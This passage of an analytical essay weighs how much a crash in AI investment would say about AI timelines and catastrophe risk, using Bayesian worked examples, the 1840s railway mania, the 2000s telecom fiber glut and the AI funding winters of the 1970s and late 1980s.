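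**A stall** is the only one of these causes that gives a strong reason to lengthen timelines. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* described growing fears, three years after ChatGPT's launch, that ever larger language models would not lead to AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord had already given one argument for such fears, based on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Using the example of xAI's Grok 4, which was trained on 200,000 chips, Ord estimated that developers would need a million times as much total training compute to get an improvement from this stage alone as large as that between successive GPT generations. This is a serious obstacle to scaling reinforcement learning, but developers could still find better methods. The fears looked premature a year later, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

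Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told *The Guardian* there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning a difficulty that researchers don't foresee and can't solve quickly (quoted in Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). He warned that such a stall could cause a financial crash. Companies are borrowing now to build data centers for models that they expect to earn far more than today's. If those models turn out no better than today's, many of the data centers will lack paying customers.

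In Bengio's scenario, the crash is real evidence about the technology. It might even come before the public evidence, since employees and large investors may hear about disappointing training runs months before anyone outside can test the models. But a crash alone doesn't show that AI has hit a wall, because any of the other four causes can also produce one. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Bengio expected smaller companies to struggle if money ran out, but major institutions and universities to continue their research. He described possibilities ranging from slower progress to AI that performs most human tasks within five years.

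How much a crash reveals about AI also depends on which companies crash. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. It puts the greatest risk in private companies with opaque valuations, makers of AI applications that competitors can easily copy, and data centers whose owners assume very heavy use. If only those companies collapsed, an outsider would learn little about AI. A collapse in the revenue of the leading chip and cloud companies would raise more doubt about the technology, because they already sell a great deal to real customers.

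### A worked example

How much should a crash of unknown cause change someone's mind? Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that someone sees a 30 percent chance of a "stall", meaning that current methods stop improving before they can automate AI research. They think a bust in the next few years has a 60 percent chance if the methods are going to stall and a 30 percent chance if they aren't.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures that match these beliefs. Current methods stall in 300 of them, and a bust occurs in 180 of those. They don't stall in the other 700, and a bust occurs in 210 of those. So there are 390 futures with a bust, and 180 of them contain a stall:

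P(stall given a bust) = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.18 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 46%

The bust has raised the chance of a stall from 30 to about 46 percent. Suppose a year passes and AI capability keeps rising. That could happen even if a stall is coming, because the current methods may keep working for another year. Suppose the chance of such a year is 30 percent if a stall is coming and 90 percent if it isn't. Of the 180 futures with a stall, 54 remain, and of the 210 without one, 189 remain. The chance of a stall is then 54 out of 243, or about 22 percent. This is lower than the person's original 30 percent, so one year of direct evidence about the models has outweighed the crash.

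With the same numbers, the chance of a stall would be about 86 percent if capability stopped rising. That is probably too high, because a bust also leaves developers with less money for chips, which alone could slow progress. The figure falls to 67 percent if capability would have only a 70 percent chance of rising after a bust even without a stall. Slow progress after a crash is therefore weaker evidence against the methods than slow progress during a boom.

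The chance of a stall also depends on what caused the bust. Suppose interest rates and blocked permits together have a 15 percent chance of causing a bust whether or not the methods stall. That leaves a 45 percent chance of a bust from other causes if the methods stall and a 15 percent chance if they don't. A bust clearly caused by interest rates would then leave the chance of a stall at 30 percent, while one clearly caused by something other than rates or permits would raise it to 56 percent.

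Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of automating AI research by 2035 if current methods don't stall, and a 10 percent chance if they do. Suppose also that such AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives.

| What the person has learned | Chance of a stall | Automated AI research by 2035 | Catastrophic risk from AI that arrives by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 59% | 5.9% |
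| A bust, cause unknown | 46% | 48% | 4.8% |
| A bust caused by interest rates or permits | 30% | 59% | 5.9% |
| A bust with some other cause | 56% | 41% | 4.1% |
| A bust, after which capability keeps rising | 22% | 64% | 6.4% |
| No bust in the period | 20% | 66% | 6.6% |

These figures treat the bust only as evidence and leave out any delay in AI development from lost funding. On these assumptions, a bust of unknown cause lowers the estimated risk by about one percentage point, which is noticeable but hardly enough to justify changing careers.

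The result depends most on how often busts happen when a technology is doing well, and history suggests they happen often. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, looking for a rapid rise and later fall in the shares of the companies behind each one. It found this pattern in about 73 percent of cases, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, and the bubbles were larger when the innovation was better known.

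The study covers only innovations that mattered, so it does not measure how often bubbles form around ones that don't. It also counts bubbles whenever they burst, not just those that burst within a few years. Still, given its findings, 30 percent looks low for the chance of a bust if there is no stall. If that chance were 50 percent, a bust would raise the chance of a stall only from 30 to 34 percent, and if it were 60 percent, a bust would leave the chance of a stall at 30 percent.

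### The demand for symmetry

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum have argued about this since 2025. Yarrow Bouchard argues in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that a crash should count heavily against near-term AGI. In Bouchard's view, the same optimism about AI's abilities drives both investment and the belief that AGI is near. If the investments fail because AI can't do what people hoped, believers in near-term AGI will have made the same mistake as the investors.

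Some members disagreed that a crash would tell them much. One pointed out that markets can fall because of export controls on rare earths, trouble at a chip factory in Taiwan or one company's decision to give up on language models. This member would revise a forecast slightly if the cause were unclear, but would trust direct information about the models more than the market. The member added that anyone who lengthens timelines after a collapse should have shortened them during the boom.

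The condition follows from probability theory. In the worked example, a bust raises the chance of a stall by 16 points, so a period without a bust must lower it, in this case by 10 points. The two changes balance when weighted by their probabilities: 39 percent × 16 points equals 61 percent × 10 points, apart from rounding. Someone who would change their estimate after a crash but doesn't change it at all as time passes without one is making an error in probability.

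During the boom, some people treated investment as evidence of progress in AI. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* argued in 2024 that technology companies usually get such decisions right, and that their plan to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars the next year was a sign they had "already seen something real". A reader who shortened timelines for that reason should lengthen them again if the companies stop spending because the models disappointed them. Anyone who dismissed the boom as mania is less justified in treating the crash as investors' considered judgment. Those who use prices as evidence should count the rise as well as the fall, since a share that rises tenfold and then halves is still worth five times its original price.

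Bouchard nevertheless holds that investment is asymmetric evidence and compares it with chess. A computer that can't play chess is strong evidence that AGI is far away, but one that plays well is only weak evidence that AGI is near. IBM's Deep Blue played competently in 1996, and AGI did not follow. The logic is valid, and it is consistent with symmetry in the strict sense, which doesn't require success and failure to change the estimate by the same amount. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of being near, that computers would certainly play chess if it were, and that they have an 80 percent chance of doing so even if it isn't. Success at chess then raises the 10 percent to only 12, while failure lowers it to zero.

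A crash in AI shares, however, wouldn't be decisive evidence that AGI is far off. Shares could easily crash when AGI was near if interest rates rose, towns refused permits, competitors cut their prices or customers were slow to change their habits. Failure at chess is decisive evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence, because a machine that had it would hardly ever fail.

Bouchard also reports finding no analyst who counts AGI as a serious reason for current share prices; the optimists expect better spreadsheets, online shopping and customer service. If so, a crash could not mean that investors had given up on AGI, since they never expected it. It could still mean that AI had failed at easier work, which would be bad news for AGI. So Bouchard's argument holds for a crash caused by products that don't work. In December 2025 Bouchard believed that the products were already failing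 and that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses. That is hard to maintain given Anthropic's sales over the next six months.

### Investors' bets and the direction of AI

People were already talking about an AI bust in August 2024, well before the 2026 sell-off, citing delayed models, weak commercial products and high costs. Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, asked what it would mean for AI safety if they were right. Piper thought much of the pessimism was careless. Electricity took decades to go from invention to widespread use, so the lack of a hugely popular AI product after a couple of years proved little. But Piper also saw a reasonable case for a bust, in which the next round of very expensive models might fail to solve the problems that would justify their cost. Many startups would then close, and progress would continue more slowly.

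Piper mainly argued that the case for worrying about AI never rested on the boom. There is no reason to think that AI which reasons as well as people, and much faster, is impossible. It would be worth a lot of money, so companies will keep trying to build it, and nobody yet knows how to supervise it safely. None of these claims depends on whether OpenAI's next model arrives on time. Piper wrote that investors need to know whether it will, but policymakers should separately ask where society is heading. If a company promises a powerful and dangerous system and fails to build it, people should be relieved to have more time.

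Even prominent sceptics accept much of this. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, told Piper that superintelligence is possible but needs a new approach that makes up for the weaknesses of language models. Piper found it hard to tell this view apart from that of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher worried about AI risk, who expects a language model to be one part of a larger system, as an engine is one part of a car.

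The argument works well for the risk that AI ever causes a catastrophe, but less well for the risk that it does so by a given date. Models that fail to justify their cost are a reason to expect dangerous AI later, as Piper concedes with the phrase "more time." This matters to anyone deciding how quickly safety research has to produce results.

Later events somewhat support Piper's caution about reading too much into market sentiment. When Piper wrote, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Two years later it was selling GPT-6.2, and Dwarkesh Patel had just switched to much shorter timelines that November, while AI shares were falling. People who relaxed in August 2024 because commentators were calling AI a bust would have lost two years of preparation.

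## What became of railways and the internet after investors lost their money?

British railway shares lost almost two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1849, while the railway network more than doubled in length. Internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year after American technology shares crashed in 2000. In both cases, most investors lost money even though they were right that the technology would matter.

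The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gave a gloomier account of this history in June 2026. It said the investment booms in canals, railroads and the internet ended in reversals that caused recessions, and that the AI boom resembles them (quoted in Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, because a country can be in recession while its trains carry more passengers. Understanding what a bust did to the technology requires tracking share prices, construction spending, physical capacity and use separately.

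### Britain's railway mania

To build a railway in the 1840s, promoters formed a company and sold shares for a small deposit. They then asked Parliament for the power to make landowners sell them land. If Parliament agreed, the company began building and collected the rest of the money from its shareholders as work went on. This process took years, so each stage of the boom peaked at a different time. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, Parliament's approvals in 1846, construction spending in 1847 and the opening of new lines in 1848.

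Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, assembled yearly figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010):

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Miles of line open | Revenue from passengers and goods (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 5.0 | 2,148 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
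| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 6,032 | 11.4 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
| 1855 | 11.3 | 8,280 | 20.5 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 |

Railway share prices more than doubled between 1843 and the autumn of 1845, and by then promoters had submitted 562 new schemes to Parliament (Quinn and Turner 2020, *Democratising Speculation*). The best-known index of railway shares then fell 64 percent, from 167.9 to 60.5, by the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, calls this a disaster for most shareholders. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20.

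About 63 percent of the railway line open in 1850 had opened after 1845, the year share prices peaked. Few shareholders were still enthusiastic by then, but they had already spent so much that they preferred to finish the lines for a small return than to abandon them. Even in 1850, with share prices close to their lowest, the companies spent as much on construction as they had in 1845.

The crash did stop many projects that were at an earlier stage. Parliament approved about 8,000 miles of new line during the mania, but companies had built only about half of it by the early 1850s, as Odlyzko (2012) notes in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*.

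Investors lost money because the new railway lines cost too much to build and carried too little traffic. Promoters had promised that a mile of line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. Construction cost 50 to 100 percent more than that, and the new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a mile each year. Each £100 invested therefore produced between £2.50 and £5 of revenue a year instead of the promised £10, and the company still had to pay for staff and coal out of that.

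Railway use kept growing after investors lost their money. Revenue, a rough measure of use, doubled between 1845 and 1850 and doubled again by 1860. Goods traffic, the smaller part of the business during the mania, overtook passenger traffic in 1852. But the network had grown so fast that revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856. The railways were therefore becoming more useful to customers even while revenue per mile made the industry look like a failure to shareholders.

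Quinn and Turner conclude that the railway bubble was far too wasteful to count as useful. In an interview with the economics columnist Tim Harford, Quinn said that much of Europe planned its railways centrally, while the bubble left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, also quotes a complaint from the 1830s that two, three or even four companies would start rival lines between the same places. Britain could have had most of the benefit for less money. But the waste mainly hurt investors, and it didn't stop people from using the trains.

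### The internet after 2000

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Many of the companies behind that fall were online shops and websites that owned little equipment. The telecommunications industry, which borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, more closely resembles today's builders of data centers. Fiber-optic cables contain strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. A strand can't carry data until it has lasers and other equipment at each end. Engineers call it "dark" until then and "lit" afterwards.

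Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and trace it to changes in technology and regulation that made demand very hard to forecast. Listed American telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. According to Noam (2006), the industry had run up over $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and in the bust its shares lost $4 trillion in value and its capital investment fell by half. More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, and Noam dates the first signs of stability to 2004.

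Telecom investment peaked in the same year as the Nasdaq, whereas railway investment in the 1840s kept rising for two years after railway shares began to fall. How soon investment falls after share prices do depends on how companies raise and commit their money, so the railway lag is not a safe guide to how long data-center construction would continue after a crash.

An estimated 95 percent of the new fiber was unused in January 2002, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Some companies had paid $1 million or more per mile to lay cable under city streets, then run out of money yards short of the buildings they meant to connect. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million, Deseret News reported in June 2001.

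The 95 percent figure is a rough measure of excess capacity because it counts strands of glass, and companies often laid spare strands on purpose to avoid the expense of digging up a street twice. Another popular figure, that the industry used only 3 percent of its capacity, measured traffic on the lit strands. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* traces it to a Merrill Lynch study of March 2001. The bank's figure for 2002 was 10.7 percent, and both numbers are averages, so the lines were busier at some times than at others. The fiber makers who raised these objections wanted to sell more fiber, but their objections had merit. There was still a huge glut by any of these measures.

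Through all of this, internet traffic grew as fast as before. Odlyzko, in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, estimated that the main American networks carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes in December 2000 and 40,000 to 70,000 in December 2001. Traffic had about doubled every year since 1997, and in 2003 Odlyzko found it still growing at close to that rate.

Much of the fiber went unused even though traffic doubled every year, because investors had expected much faster growth. The best-known claim was that traffic doubled every hundred days, which would multiply it by about 12 in a year and 2,000 in three years. Doubling once a year multiplies it by 8 in three years. A company that built for the faster rate could go bankrupt even though its market was growing very quickly by ordinary standards. An AI company whose revenue doubles every year could also go bankrupt if it borrowed on the assumption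 that revenue would triple.

The glut also lasted a long time. After a bust that had lasted most of the decade, Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reported that much of this fiber was still unused, though nobody knew how much. That casts doubt on the assertion by the consultancy Creative Strategies, in *The AI Bubble Question*, that companies were using all of it by 2010.

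### Perez's turning point

The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that a crash is a normal stage in the life of a major technology. Burnett summarizes the theory in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*. Perez divides economic history since the Industrial Revolution into five surges of about 50 to 60 years each. The surges began, in order, with mechanized cotton mills; steam and railways; steel and electricity; oil and mass production; and computers and telecommunications.

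Each surge starts with an installation period. Investors looking for quick gains pour money into the new technology, build far more than anyone can yet use, and create a bubble. When the bubble bursts, a crisis follows. Technology Magazine's *What is Carlota Perez's deployment framework?* (2026) describes this turning point as the stage when governments regulate and capital moves back toward practical uses. During the deployment period that follows, established businesses rather than speculators provide most of the money, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

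Bankruptcy helps explain how a crash could speed up adoption. Suppose a company borrows $100 million to build a network, and its owners and lenders want a 10 percent return. It has to earn $10 million a year after running costs. If it goes bankrupt and someone buys the network for $20 million, the new owner needs only $2 million a year for the same return. The new owner can therefore cut prices sharply, and customers who could not afford the network before can start to use it.

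If AI follows this pattern, a crash would come near the middle of its history and most of its effects would come later. Someone who lowered their risk estimate because of the crash would be doing so just before AI spread widely. Burnett thinks a sixth surge may be under way, and Creative Strategies sets out a similar scenario in which AI is still in its installation period. But AI may instead be a late product of the computer surge. In that case, its turning point was the crash of 2000, and the theory gives no particular reason to expect another.

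The more serious problem is how Carlota Perez chose her cases. Her list of revolutions includes only technologies that changed the economy, so all of them recovered from their crashes. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often technologies recover. Lü Peng, a commentator quoted on Perez's *In the press* page, says that if a technology never crosses a "minimum viable threshold", the crash is an endpoint instead of a turning point.

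During an investment mania in the mid-1820s, British investors put £43 million, over 10 percent of a year's GDP, into foreign loans and new companies, most prominently mines in Latin America. People in the 1840s regarded the money as almost completely lost. In the 1830s investors turned to railways. Those shares crashed as well, but investors who held on did well in the end, which encouraged the much larger mania of the 1840s. Someone who lived through both crashes could not have told from share prices alone which investments would recover.

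Even when a technology succeeds, some versions of it can fail. Harford notes that promoters in the 1830s also offered trains driven by sails, and rocket-powered trains that were supposed to reach several hundred miles an hour. We remember railways as a success because steam locomotives succeeded. Similarly, AI could eventually transform the economy even if large language models turn out to be the wrong way to build it.

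The objection refutes the inference that AI must recover because it has crashed. It is weaker against the claim that people will keep using the AI that already exists. By 1845 trains had carried paying passengers for years, and by 2026 customers were paying AI companies tens of billions of dollars, so those products were already useful by any reasonable standard. Whether current methods can produce AI that does research better than people is a separate question, and Odlyzko doubts that railways can help answer it. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

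### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

A larger boom can do more damage when it ends, so people often compare booms by investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The commonly cited figures are easy to misread. A chart in Parekh (2026), *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts "peak" investment at 1.1 percent of American GDP for the internet and telecom, 2.2 percent for railroads and 3.6 percent for AI.

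The figure for AI is an average rather than a peak, and most of the money has yet to be spent. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data centers by 2032 and to start work on another 118 gigawatts that will be finished later. One gigawatt costs about $41 billion, so the completed sites would cost about $7.5 trillion, and early work on the later ones would bring the total to $10.3 trillion. Spread over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, that averages 3.63 percent of GDP.

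Other estimates use different definitions:

| Boom | Share of GDP | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% | Actual spending in the peak year | Odlyzko |
| British railways, 1845–1852 | 3.9% | Average actual spending, from the yearly figures | Odlyzko |
| American AI, 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Average projected spending | Van Nieuwerburgh |

The British railway mania and the projected AI buildout are about the same size when averaged over eight years. Comparing the railways' peak year with AI's average would make the railways look twice as large. But Britain actually spent the money, while the AI figure depends on plans that may fail. Parekh reports that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35 percent of planned American data-center capacity credible. If that share applied to Van Nieuwerburgh's whole total, AI's average would be about 1.3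 percent of GDP.

AI investment had already reached about that level. An Advisor Perspectives column (2025) puts it at 1.2 to 1.3 percent of American GDP, compared with 1 percent for telecom at its peak and 6 percent for railroads. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS publication by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), gives only 0.8 percent for American data centers, the equipment inside them and factories that make information technology. The column suggests that such estimates differ partly because official figures for domestic investment leave out imported technology.

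As a share of the economy, AI investment has therefore probably passed the telecom boom, though not by much on these estimates. It is harder to say whether it will pass American railroad investment, because estimates for the railroads range from 2.2 to 6 percent.

### What would a bust leave behind?

Railway track and buried fiber-optic cable last for decades, but AI chips wear out or become outdated within years. Van Nieuwerburgh breaks down the $8.2 billion cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus into $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. So about two-thirds of the money goes to the part with the shortest useful life.

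This makes bankruptcy less helpful to the next owner. Suppose someone buys an old campus whose chips are no longer worth running, and gets the buildings and power infrastructure for half of what they cost. That saves $1.3 billion, but new equipment still costs $5.6 billion, so the total falls by about 16 percent, from $8.2 billion to $6.9 billion. The buyer of a bankrupt fiber network could save far more, because the most expensive part was already in the ground and still worked. The campus's connection to the electricity grid would also attract buyers. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power and suitable sites to be as important to the growth of AI as better chips and models.

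Railway shareholders kept paying because a half-built bridge is useless. AI companies make their largest purchase, the chips, after they put up a data center, so they can postpone buying them and leave the building partly empty. Contracts may prevent this in many cases, but where they don't, spending on AI could fall faster after a crash than spending on railways did.

Spare capacity is another difference. If only 5 percent of fiber was lit in 2001, lighting all of it would have made room for about 20 times as much traffic, enough for traffic to double every year for more than four years. Engineers could also send more data through each strand by putting better equipment on its ends. Telecom companies could therefore serve the growth in traffic without laying much new cable.

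AI had no comparable reserve in late 2026, because the hyperscalers had more demand than their working data centers could meet. A bust might free some chips by reducing demand, and better methods would let developers serve more people with the chips they had, much as better lasers let existing fiber carry more data. That could be enough for the use of existing models to keep growing. It might not be enough to train new frontier models (the most capable at a given time), because developers have trained successive generations on far more compute and have usually got it by buying new chips.

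### Who keeps paying?

Most railway and telecom companies depended on the business that had lost their investors money. The hyperscalers also have profits from other businesses, which is the best reason to expect AI investment to fall less than telecom investment did.

That reason is weaker than it was in 2024. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash these companies generate from their operations. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) had already described a shift from cash to debt. AI companies sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and their outstanding loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, reached $200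 billion.

Lenders then became more careful. According to Parekh's figures, worldwide borrowing for AI fell 80 percent, from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Borrowing often varies from month to month, so one low month doesn't prove that the market has closed. But the drop fits the rise in borrowing costs that followed in October.

If lenders refused the five companies altogether, the companies could still pay for construction with cash from their operations. Suppose those operations produce $750 billion a year and three-quarters of it goes into construction. Spending would then be about $560 billion, which is 30 percent less than the $800 billion projected for 2026 but still well above the 2025 total. The telecom industry, which had no comparable cash to fall back on, cut its investment by half. The $560 billion estimate assumes that the companies would want to keep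 spending, but shareholders who have just lost a lot of money might insist on getting more of the cash themselves.

Quinn takes some comfort from banks having mostly stayed out of the 1840s bubble, which limited the damage when it burst. Banks' exposure is harder to judge now. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that leases, joint ventures and specially created borrowing companies make it difficult to see who would bear the losses, and that many of the lenders depend on the same few tenants.

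### New lines and new research

Use of railways and the internet kept growing through both busts, but it relied on capacity built during the booms, and new construction slowed. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of railway in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850. Annual railway investment fell to less than a quarter of its peak by 1851 and stayed low for the rest of the decade. Telecom companies laid comparatively little new fiber for most of the 2000s.

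After the pause, another railway mania followed in the 1860s. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, found that it added about as much track as the mania of the 1840s. Investors had tried again within 20 years of a famous disaster, and many of them lost money again. A bust that delays AI investment could likewise be followed by another boom, so someone who lowers their estimate of the risk of catastrophe before 2035 may have little reason to lower their estimate for the whole century.

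These cases are good evidence that people and businesses would keep using AI after a crash. The models would still work, many customers would still find them useful, and bankrupt owners might have to rent out their chips cheaply. Any danger from the wide use of models as capable as today's would therefore remain, and might increase if lower prices brought in more users.

The railway and internet busts are much less informative about more capable AI models. Railways could succeed in 1860 by carrying more coal at the speeds of 1845, and the internet could transform shopping without a new kind of cable. But much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The most relevant evidence about those from either bust may be Noam's remark that telecom research and development "withered" when the money ran out. That is some reason to expect a long fall in AI spending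 to slow AI research too, though AI developers already use their models to help build the next ones, which telecom companies could not do with their networks.

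## Did cuts in funding stop AI research in earlier decades?

Two earlier rounds of funding cuts each ended some AI projects, but research in the field continued. These cuts are more direct evidence than railways or telecoms of what happens to AI when money runs short. In the 1970s, British and American agencies withdrew support from work on robots and speech. In the late 1980s, a young AI industry collapsed, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its main AI budget by about a third. Several methods behind today's AI date from the years around this second round of cuts, though computers could not make full use of them until a decade or more later.

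### A quarrel in Edinburgh

A feud among researchers at Edinburgh University led to the British cuts. Donald Michie founded an AI group there in 1963 and wanted to build intelligent robots. Two senior colleagues who joined him were more interested in using computers to understand the mind. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007), a later head of the department recalls that they fell out and that their main sponsor, the Science Research Council, heard about it. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the whole field.

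Lighthill had no expertise in AI and spent 39 working days on his review. He approved of industrial automation, which had brought tangible gains according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and of computer models of the brain. He thought little of the research meant to connect the two, which was mostly building robots. The council published his review in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) with comments from four other scientists. One of them, Michie, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily.

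Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council had given Lighthill guidance before he began. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), writing that the council wanted a reason to stop funding Michie's lab.

Lighthill did make a serious technical objection, based on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks for a mathematical proof has to choose among several moves at each step. If there are ten choices each time, there are a million possible six-step proofs and a trillion possible twelve-step ones. A computer that runs a thousand times faster can therefore search only three steps further. Lighthill concluded that this growth would soon cancel out any benefit from better computers. He was right about programs that search this way, but not about later methods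 that learn from examples, which have improved greatly with more compute.

Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted for a decade. By 1973 the Edinburgh group had a robot, Freddy II, that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The next year a university committee recommended breaking up Edinburgh's AI school, and Michie was left with a small separate unit. Neither Howe nor Haigh gives a total for the British cuts, but the new AI department had only four academic staff when government money returned in 1983, and it soon grew to 15. Even while funding was low, David Warren at Edinburgh developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japanese AI research in the 1980s.

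### DARPA asks for results

In the 1960s DARPA gave generous grants to a few American AI labs, mainly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and asked for little in return. The Vietnam War turned Congress against this arrangement. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Pentagon to fund only research with a direct military use. Congress soon repealed it, but *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that the Pentagon kept following it.

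George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted every project to have milestones and a measure of success. When a group of AI researchers told him his job was to give money to good people and ask no questions, he called that irresponsible. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the budget of DARPA's computing office at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent by 1980. Heilmeier also held the office's total budget roughly level through years of high inflation.

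Robotics and speech research suffered most. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lighthill's report and a similar American review led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. DARPA had promised speech research $3 million a year for five years from 1971 to develop systems that could recognize a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY program at least came close to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had settled in advance how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers decided the effort had failed. DARPA cancelled the planned second five years and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

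### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh thinks the first AI winter never happened. His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society for computer scientists. It grew from 1,241 in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, or about 23 percent a year during what people usually describe as the worst of the winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the decade.

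Haigh argues that a few famous researchers have shaped how the field remembers the period. They ran labs that had been funded through informal agreements, so they noticed when DARPA began to ask for paperwork, and they later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. Even these labs may not have lost much money. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "diminish much", though the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results.

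But membership of a society measures interest in a subject, and 3,500 interested people still need funding to do research. A student who pays a small annual fee counts as much as a professor with a laboratory. Roland and Shiman's figures come closer to measuring the money available for research. In 1981 DARPA's director told Congress that the agency's funding, after inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. It still hadn't recovered by 1979. SIGART's numbers are also weak evidence about Britain, where Howe saw the decline first-hand.

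These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A lab can receive about the same number of dollars each year while inflation reduces what they buy and its sponsor demands more applied work. Haigh has since described a funding "frost" at the three elite labs, according to a summary of an interview on the podcast network TWiT. That word seems fair for the United States, but the cuts were more severe in Britain, at least for people who built robots.

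### The bust of the late 1980s

Nobody seriously disputes the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply "if this, then that" rules collected from human specialists. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists such as doctors and engineers, wrote down the rules, tested them on known cases and corrected the mistakes. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON, which had 480 rules in its first version, to work out which parts a customer's order required. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

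The problem with expert systems was maintaining them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, as Haigh notes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). Companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, then found they had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, which few could afford. The systems were also what the AI pioneer John McCarthy called "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one useless.

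The makers of Lisp machines, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., failed for a different reason. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) examines both firms, which sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the favorite programming language of AI researchers. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems then improved so quickly that customers no longer needed special hardware, and the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987. Investors lost money, but programmers could run AI software on cheaper computers.

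Governments had helped inflate the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose goals included computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, alarmed American politicians. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion program meant to produce a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. According to the National Research Council, total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

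DARPA had already begun to lose patience with AI. Jacob Schwartz, who took over its computing office in late 1987, believed that AI lacked basic ideas that money couldn't supply. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. He cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 and ended the self-driving vehicle project. But he gave more money to speech recognition and to Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, and began to fund research on neural networks. DARPA restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

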